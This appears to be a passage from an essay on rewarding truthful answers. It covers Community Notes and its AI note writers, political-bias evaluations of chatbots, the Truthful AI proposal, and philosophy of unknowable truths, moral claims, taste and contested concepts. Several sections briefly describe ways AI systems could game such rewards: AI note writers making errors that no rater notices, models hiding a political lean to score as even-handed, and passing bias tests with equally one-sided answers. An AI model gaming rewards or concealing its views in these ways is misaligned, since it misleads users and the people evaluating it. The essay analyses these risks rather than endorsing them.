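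*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several other defenses that X has, including a search for groups of accounts that rate notes together and a waiting period in which notes provisionally rated helpful collect more ratings. Ratings also aren't weighted by how much a rater owns, unlike the token votes that settle disputed bets.

X also rewards the raters. New volunteers must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts. This is a form of output agreement, so a newcomer who expects a good note to fail does better by rating it unhelpful or not rating it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the formula gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for ideology, and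 propose a version that accounts for rater quality. Neither proposal would protect against raters who consistently make the same mistake.

Since 2025, X has also let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran one from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared the 1,614 notes it published on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI's notes higher, but the AI and human notes were submitted at different times, which makes it hard to compare how often each kind was shown.

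*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have made Community Notes faster and increased the number of notes X shows. It cites an Indicator article headlined "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes". Human raters still decide which notes appear. If developers trained the AI writers on those ratings, though, they would be rewarding them for convincing both camps. An AI writer could earn that reward by finding better evidence, by choosing only posts that both camps already doubt, or by making errors that neither camp notices.

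### Grading a chatbot for political bias

AI companies can't ask two camps to approve every answer before a user sees it, so they test their models for political bias in advance. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a set of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, and looks for five faults:

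- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity most. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to this evaluation.

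Edwards (2025) points out in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets five behaviors. A model can avoid all five by staying calm, attributing every opinion to someone else and describing each side. If asked whether the school closures were worth it, a model would score better by reporting what supporters and critics say than by giving its own conclusion, however well it had studied the evidence.

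For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to defend the Democrats' health policy and another to defend the Republicans'. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether a model's two answers to each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Separate scores measured how often models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused.

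| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in only 46% of its answers. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when users ask for persuasive essays, but two equally exaggerated essays can also pass.

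The test works less well on questions where the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 20 good studies found that a policy worked and one poor study found that it didn't. If a model has to support both positions equally well, it must make the poor study sound stronger than it is or leave out some of the good ones. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

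Graders can also mistake a bland answer for a fair one, even when they usually agree with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

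### Training toward the test

Even-handedness is part of the training as well as the testing. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. When the evidence favors one side's position, that trait can conflict with saying so. Training for it can also reward insincerity, because a model that leans one way can earn more reward by hiding it.

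Scores have risen since the first test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published in April, reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was still using the 1,350 pairs in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by a machine-run website, found a similar pattern on a small scale. Two outside grading models passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 and 36 of 36 pairs, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. In a separate set of yes-or-no questions, both models sometimes declined to give a one-word answer to either side's version, which is even-handed but uninformative.

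A model that writes balanced text may still have a strong preference. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

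GPT looked quite different on more ordinary writing tasks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, and every model except Grok usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The two studies covered different countries and tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

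Forced choices are rare in practice. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. A hidden preference could matter more when it affects which facts a model includes in a summary, and a check of tone and length may miss that.

There is still a good case for even-handedness. On a question of values, such as how much schooling is worth giving up to save a life, a company has no answer key, and a chatbot that pushed its own view could sway millions of people toward it. But many disputes mix values with facts. How many lives school closures saved is a factual question, even though people's answers often follow their politics. Treating it as a matter of opinion would give a false estimate the same standing as a careful one.

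### Who would set a standard of truth?

Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in *Truthful AI* (2021). They want laws or social norms that hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, and institutions that judge whether systems meet it before and after release. The proposed standard is to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This is easier to judge than lying, because nobody has to establish what the system believed or intended.

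The standard can apply even when nobody knows the answer. If a chatbot says that closing the schools saved exactly 15,000 lives, an evaluator can't check the number but can object that no available evidence justifies such confidence. The chatbot could safely say that one panel of forecasters estimated 15,000, or that the studies disagree. It could also avoid every negligent falsehood by declining to answer, so the standard would need to be combined with a reward for usefulness.

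Evaluators still have to decide what is likely to be false. If they all trust a faulty textbook formula, they will see a chatbot that has found the error as negligent. An evaluator could reduce this risk by penalizing only claims that conflict with very strong evidence and by letting the chatbot present its reasons, but most contested claims would then go unpenalized.

*Truthful AI* also warns that political interests could take control of the evaluators and use the standard for censorship and propaganda. A government that had closed the schools, for example, would have an interest in which estimates counted as negligent. Companies already face political pressure over their own tests. In July 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. When Anthropic published its evaluation that November,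 Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

Openness makes capture easier to detect. X publishes its scoring code and ratings, and Anthropic publishes its test questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun both and check them for bias in their design. A truthfulness institution could publish the evidence behind each ruling and allow appeals. Critics could then show that it had ignored a study or applied a stricter standard to one side, even if they couldn't prove how many lives the closures saved.

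## Is truth on questions that never resolve beyond any measured reward?

Publishing the evidence behind a ruling helps only if there is evidence to publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) uses whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock as an example of a question that nobody has any way to settle. A payer could ask every living historian and still have no basis for rewarding the right answer.

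### Why the true answer can't earn more

A reward is calculated from what the payer can observe. Suppose everything the payer might observe before paying, including other people's reports, instrument readings and documents, has exactly the same probability whether or not Socrates sneezed.

Answering "yes" then earns an average of a, and answering "no" earns an average of b, whether or not he sneezed. For the reward to favor the truth, a would have to be larger than b if he sneezed and smaller than b if he didn't, which is impossible because neither average depends on what he did. The payer can make "yes" or "no" the better-paid answer, but can't ensure that the better-paid answer is the true one. A larger prize, a cleverer formula or a language-model judge makes no difference, because each would have to be based on the same observations.

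If the evidence is faint instead of absent, the reward can favor the truth slightly. Suppose payments range from zero to B dollars, and let d be the most that the truth of the claim can change the probability of anything the payer might observe. The average payment for a given answer then differs by at most B × d between the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. So in at least one of these cases, the true answer earns at most B × d more on average than the false one. If the maximum payment is $100 and d is 0.001, someone who knew the truth would gain at most 10 cents on average by reporting it in that case.

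The payer can make up for a small d by raising B, but nothing makes up for a d of zero. The argument doesn't apply to random checks, because even a small chance of learning the answer makes d larger than zero.

### Witnesses, shared errors and lost evidence

People can have evidence about a question that will never be resolved. Suppose 300 people went to an unrecorded piano recital in 1975. Nobody will ever settle whether the pianist skipped a page, but some of the listeners may remember. Those who noticed a skipped page will expect others to have noticed too, so peer methods can reward them for reporting it. Similarly, in the original school panel, a colleague's chance of a "yes" signal is 50 percentage points higher if the closure saved lives, so d is at least 0.5 if the colleagues answer honestly.

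Evidence can also mislead everyone in the same way. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), recounts how the medieval scholar Scotus Erigena explained a line of poetry in which hellebore, a poisonous plant, killed Socrates. Erigena wrote that Helleborus was an eminent Greek philosopher who had defeated Socrates in an argument, and that Socrates took it to heart and died. Students who had read only this commentary would sincerely agree that Helleborus was a philosopher, whether or not he was.

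As with the sneeze, a payer who sees only the students' reports can't favor the truth. But this failure can be fixed, because other books describe hellebore as a plant. The payer can recruit someone who has read them, or hold back part of the payment in case someone reads them later. The failure caused by the textbook error on the school panel can also be fixed if the data that would expose the error still exist.

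As far as anyone knows, the sneeze left no trace. A guard may have heard it, but no account survives. It is just as impossible to find out whether Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon, another of the encyclopedia's examples.

The dreamer may be the only person with any evidence of a dream. If Amir dreamed about a horse last night, he can report it honestly, and his report then depends on the truth. But if nobody else's evidence is related to his dream, the payer can base the payment only on whether he reports a horse, so someone who invented the horse would earn as much as Amir.

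### Good reasons and honest aims

People can have good reasons to believe the true answer even when the reward can't favor it. Suppose sleep laboratories found that people sneeze in their sleep on one night in 500. A historian who knew this would have good reason to think that Socrates didn't sneeze in his sleep on a given night. The payer could reward the historian's research by asking for a forecast of how often new volunteers will sneeze in their sleep and scoring it with a proper scoring rule.

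This reward would encourage an answer that is right for 499 nights out of 500, but "no" would get the same reward even if that particular night was the exception. Similarly, for many unanswerable questions, general knowledge supports a probability, and whoever gives the reward can test that knowledge but not the single case.

People can also aim at the truth without being paid for it. A historian on a flat fee has no financial reason to be accurate or to lie, but may still work hard to get the answer right out of curiosity or professional pride.

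A language model may likewise acquire a habit of honesty from training on questions that people can check, and keep it on questions that they can't. As with eliciting latent knowledge, people couldn't use scores to tell this model from one that only imitates human conclusions, but an honest model is still possible.

### Does every question have an answer?

So far the argument has assumed that Socrates either sneezed or didn't. *Metaphysical realists* accept this because they hold that the world is as it is independently of what anyone thinks or can find out about it. On their view, "Socrates sneezed" is true if he sneezed and false if he didn't. They can likewise say that if everyone in the future dismissed conscious experiences as illusions, everyone would be wrong, and a reward for agreeing with them would reward a false answer.

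The British philosopher Michael Dummett challenged this view by asking what it takes to understand a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use, so people who understand a sentence must be able to use it correctly. People show that they understand "it is raining" by saying it when they see rain, and cosmologists show that they understand "the entropy of the Big Bang was remarkably low" by accepting it when they have evidence that justifies it.

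In both cases, the speakers respond to evidence, but nothing they could do would show that they grasp what it is for a sentence to be true when no evidence could ever count for or against it. Dummett argued that a sentence's meaning therefore can't depend on a condition that no evidence could bear on. On this view, nobody is entitled to assume that "Socrates sneezed that night" must be either true or false.

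The dispute has consequences for logic. Dummett's model was *intuitionism*, a school in the philosophy of mathematics that equates the truth of a mathematical statement with the existence of a proof. Before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a realist could say that it was already either true or false, while an intuitionist had no guarantee that it was either. In the 1930s, mathematicians completed a proof of one of Gauss's conjectures by showing that it followed whether a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis was true or false. An intuitionist can't accept that argument without first settling whether the generalized hypothesis is true.

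Dummett treated realism about each subject as a separate question, so someone could reject it for arithmetic and accept it for the past. Wright adds in *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981) that accepting that every statement is true or false doesn't by itself commit anyone to truths beyond all verification. It means only that we can't guarantee that every truth is one we could establish. An intuitionist would question the further step from there to the possibility of truths that nobody could establish.

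Perhaps the most persuasive realist reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we can understand a sentence without having access to the fact it describes. To understand the claim that Socrates sneezed in his sleep, it seems enough to know who Socrates was and to have seen other people sleep and sneeze. This is convincing for sneezes, which are usually easy to detect, but less so for things that no one could ever detect, such as a spirit in every stone that affects nothing.

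The two views have the same practical result for whoever gives the reward, because the reward can't pick out the true answer if realists are right, and there may not be one if Dummett is right. But the views differ on what a careful respondent should say. A realist can reasonably give a 0.2% chance that Socrates sneezed. Someone who follows Dummett can say what the sleep research suggests, but may object to treating the number as the chance of a hidden fact.

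### What would have happened

The ministry's question raises a further problem, because it concerns something that didn't happen. A course handout on Dummett, *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, discusses a person who dies without ever having been in danger. A behaviorist, who takes bravery to be nothing more than acting bravely in danger, would say that the claim “this person was brave” is neither true nor false. A realist would say the person was either brave or not, even if nobody can tell which.

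Peirce described a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He asked whether it would be false to say that the diamond was soft. He answered that it wouldn't, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact", but only of how best to arrange the facts we have. Applied to the schools, this would mean that the number of lives saved is a convenient summary of what we know about infections, not a further fact that the epidemiologists might get wrong.

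Peirce later changed his mind about the diamond, and few people would say that an untouched diamond might be soft. Other diamonds are hard because of their crystal structure, and an untouched one has the same structure, so it would have been hard too. Predictions about schools have weaker support of the same kind, from infection data and from places that kept their schools open. There is therefore evidence on the question about schools, even if there is no exact number of lives saved to discover.

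### Truth as the end of inquiry

Peirce also proposed a definition of truth that would rule out permanently hidden answers. True opinions, he wrote, are those "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which one scientist might measure from the movements of Venus and another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as the methods improve.

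Peirce allowed that people might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts, but the claim would still be false if further investigation, perhaps by another species, would overturn it. So a reward for agreeing with today's experts isn't a reward for truth in Peirce's sense. A market that pays according to a later, better-informed forecast comes closer, but it ends after a few more reports, while Peirce's inquiry continues for as long as necessary.

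Peirce himself raised the obvious objection that some facts are lost, mentioning forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that we can't know that any particular question would remain unsolved if people investigated it for long enough. He argued that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what stars are made of, and that we can't say what science might discover in ten thousand years, or a billion.

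That is a good reason not to declare a question hopeless too soon. But the stars are a favorable example, because their light already carried evidence of their composition to Earth and scientists only had to learn to read it. If the sneeze left no trace, or its effects can no longer be separated from those of everything else that happened in Athens, another billion years of investigation won't help. Peirce's definition then implies either that there is no truth about the sneeze or that the truth depends on what investigators would have found if they had been there. The second is more plausible, but it gives the payer no evidence today.

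### A proof that some truths can't be known

In 1963, the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that causes trouble for anyone who thinks that every truth can be known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to an anonymous referee's report from 1945, whose author turned out to be the logician Alonzo Church. Let p stand for any claim, such as "Socrates sneezed that night". The proof goes like this:

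1. Assume that every truth can be known, meaning that it is possible for someone to know it at some time.
2. Suppose there is a truth, p, that nobody ever knows.
3. The longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is then also true. By step 1, it must be possible for someone to know it.
4. Anyone who knew this statement would know both halves of it. They would know that p, and they would know that nobody ever knows that p.
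5. People can know only what is true, so nobody would ever know that p. But the person in step 4 does know it, which is a contradiction. The longer statement therefore can't be known.
6. Step 5 contradicts step 3. So if every truth can be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In other words, every truth is in fact known by someone at some time.

Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, so the proof seems to show that some truths can't be known. To see what this means for a reward, suppose a bookmaker takes bets on the longer statement, "Socrates sneezed that night, and nobody will ever know it". The bookmaker can never confirm that the bet has won, because finding out that Socrates sneezed would make the second half false.

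The proof allows that p itself could have been known. A guard could have heard the sneeze and written it down, which would have made the longer statement false. The British philosopher Neil Tennant therefore proposes limiting the principle in step 1 to claims that someone could know without contradiction. Dummett proposed limiting it to simple claims and building up the truth of complex ones from those. Critics object that such limits seem to have no justification beyond avoiding the paradox. Tennant replies that the more interesting dispute is whether some truths are unknowable because of their subject, not just their logical form. That is also the dispute that matters to a payer, who is unlikely to ask about the longer statement.

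Another reply uses intuitionist logic, in which "no truth is unknown" doesn't imply "every truth is known". Timothy Williamson pointed out this option in 1982, and Dummett later welcomed it. But in this logic, the assumption in step 1 has the odd consequence that a claim is false if nobody ever knows it. If nobody ever knows whether Socrates sneezed, then it is false that he sneezed and also false that he didn't, which is a contradiction. So people who accept this reply can't say of any particular question that it will never be settled either way. They can say only that not every question gets settled.

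Other philosophers look for a mistake in the proof. Dorothy Edgington suggests that someone in a different possible situation, where a guard was listening, could know that Socrates sneezed unheard in ours. Williamson doubts that such a person could have thoughts about our situation in particular, since nothing connects them to it. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that "nobody" refers to different people in different possible situations, so the statement changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3, but Williamson denies this. J. C. Beall would accept that some claims are both known and not known. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof fails and, if so, where.

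### Moral claims

Moral disputes seem different from the sneeze, because people on both sides may know all the relevant facts. *Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the payer would like to reward accuracy, and the main question is whether people's judgments contain evidence of moral truth.

The payer can compare moral theories and ask whether people's judgments would differ if one theory were correct rather than another. It would be a mistake to compare a world where capital punishment is wrong with an otherwise identical world where it isn't, because most moral realists think that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way.

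Gilbert Harman gave a reason to doubt it in 1977. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat will judge the act wrong. Harman argued that the person's upbringing and psychology fully explain this judgment, so the act's actual wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that moral facts do explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, and therefore why people came to believe he was depraved.

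If Sturgeon is right, careful moral judgments are evidence of moral truth, and agreement between people from different traditions could be worth rewarding. But if Harman is right, people may agree because they were taught the same views, like students who all read the same commentary. Measuring how much people agree can't settle the dispute, because shared upbringing could produce as much agreement as shared insight.

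Someone who is unsure can still reward the factual and logical parts of a moral argument. Whether capital punishment deters murder is a factual question, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a logical one. A respondent can also say how uncertain they are about the moral conclusion, but there is no outcome for a scoring rule to check that probability against.

Opponents of moral realism would set other targets:

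- *Expressivists* think that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval, and don't report facts. The natural target is sincerity, along with the quality of the reasons people give for their attitudes.
- *Error theorists*, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims try to report facts that don't exist. A perfectly accurate respondent would deny that anything is right or wrong, so a reward for accuracy would collect the same denial every time.
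- *Cultural relativists* think that moral truth depends on a society's standards. Accuracy about those standards is something that surveys can partly check, but a reward based on them would penalize reformers.

Whoever sets the reward takes a position even by choosing the target that is easiest to measure. If they reward accurate predictions of public opinion on a moral question, for example, they treat cultural relativism as correct unless they make clear that the prediction isn't an answer to the moral question.

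### Matters of taste

Suppose Amir says that liquorice is delicious and Ben says that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, yet neither has made a mistake. Max Kölbel called this *faultless disagreement* in a 2004 article. If "delicious" meant "delicious to me", there would be no disagreement, because Amir could agree that Ben dislikes liquorice. Kölbel proposes instead that the same claim can be true from Amir's perspective and false from Ben's. On his view, people make a mistake only if they believe something false from their own perspective.

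On this view, the reward should target sincerity. Peer methods suit that target well because Amir's enjoyment of liquorice is some evidence that other people enjoy it, and the payer doesn't need to decide who is right.

John MacFarlane argued in a 2014 book that the truth of a claim about taste depends on the tastes of whoever assesses it, who may be the speaker years later. On this view, if Amir stops liking liquorice at 40, he should say that his childhood claim that it was tasty was false and retract it, even though he was entitled to make it at the time. A reward for accuracy would therefore depend on who assesses the answer and when. The same answer could earn a bonus from a payer who likes liquorice and a penalty after the payer's tastes change. Rewarding answers for being sincere when they were given avoids this problem.

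Payers who want to know what they will enjoy should ask that directly, as in "Will I like this restaurant?" They will know the answer once they have eaten there, so an ordinary scoring rule can reward the forecast. Faultless disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken, is harder to accept in ethics than in matters of taste, because someone who thinks torture is wrong usually also thinks its defenders are mistaken.

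### Concepts that people never stop disputing

Two respondents may disagree about whether it was democratic for a minister to close the schools by decree. One says yes, because voters chose the government and can remove it, while the other says no, because the families affected had no part in the decision. They may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about what counts as democratic.

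Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes of this kind are genuine and reasonable even though no argument can end them. Art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" were the main examples. Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept:

- To apply it is to credit someone with a valuable achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
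- What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
- All sides recognize the authority of the same original example or tradition.
- Competition between the sides plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was valuable in that example.

For democracy, the parts include the power to remove governments, equal access to political office and active participation by citizens. The shared tradition is a long history of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie admitted that none of the examples fits all seven conditions perfectly, and wondered whether competition over the word "democracy" might inflame conflicts more than it improves government.

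The last two conditions are meant to separate these concepts from mere confusion. If two people use one word for unrelated things, they can stop arguing once they notice. The dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit could have ended too, because calling an outfit a suit doesn't credit anyone with a valuable achievement, and the betting site could easily have defined the word in advance. A ministry that defines "democratic" in advance can check answers against its definition, but it has then taken a side. The reward would measure accuracy under that definition, and the ministry should say so.

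Gallie thought that arguments about these concepts can be better or worse, even without a rule for deciding who is right. He imagined teams that play a game like skittles in different styles, some relying on speed and others on direction. There are no points or judges, and each team's supporters insist that their side plays best. Then the fast team plays so well that a wavering supporter of another team changes sides. Loyal supporters of the other teams don't switch, but they are impressed and see that their own teams must improve. Gallie concluded that an argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and that it can make changing sides reasonable for someone who was already close to doing so.

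This suggests rewarding the quality of reasons. A payer could ask people on each side which of their opponents' arguments was hardest to answer, without asking whether they changed their minds. This would give respondents a reason to find and address their opponents' best objections. Like other judges, opponents can mistake eloquence for a good reason. They would also have to be willing to admit when an argument is strong.

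Stated uncertainty is less useful here. If a respondent gives a 60% chance that the decree was democratic, no further fact about the decree would show whether 60% was too high. It would be more informative to say which parts of democracy the decision respected, which it violated and how much weight each side gives them. That doesn't settle the choice between the sides, and Gallie pointed out that people often can't postpone such choices. A government has to decide whether it may close schools by decree, even if the argument about democracy never ends.

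Rewarding one side's use of a contested word could also damage the competition that Gallie valued. If a company trained a popular chatbot to treat democracy as only the power to vote governments out, millions of people would hear that version far more often than its rivals. They might come to agree on it without anyone answering the case for participation.
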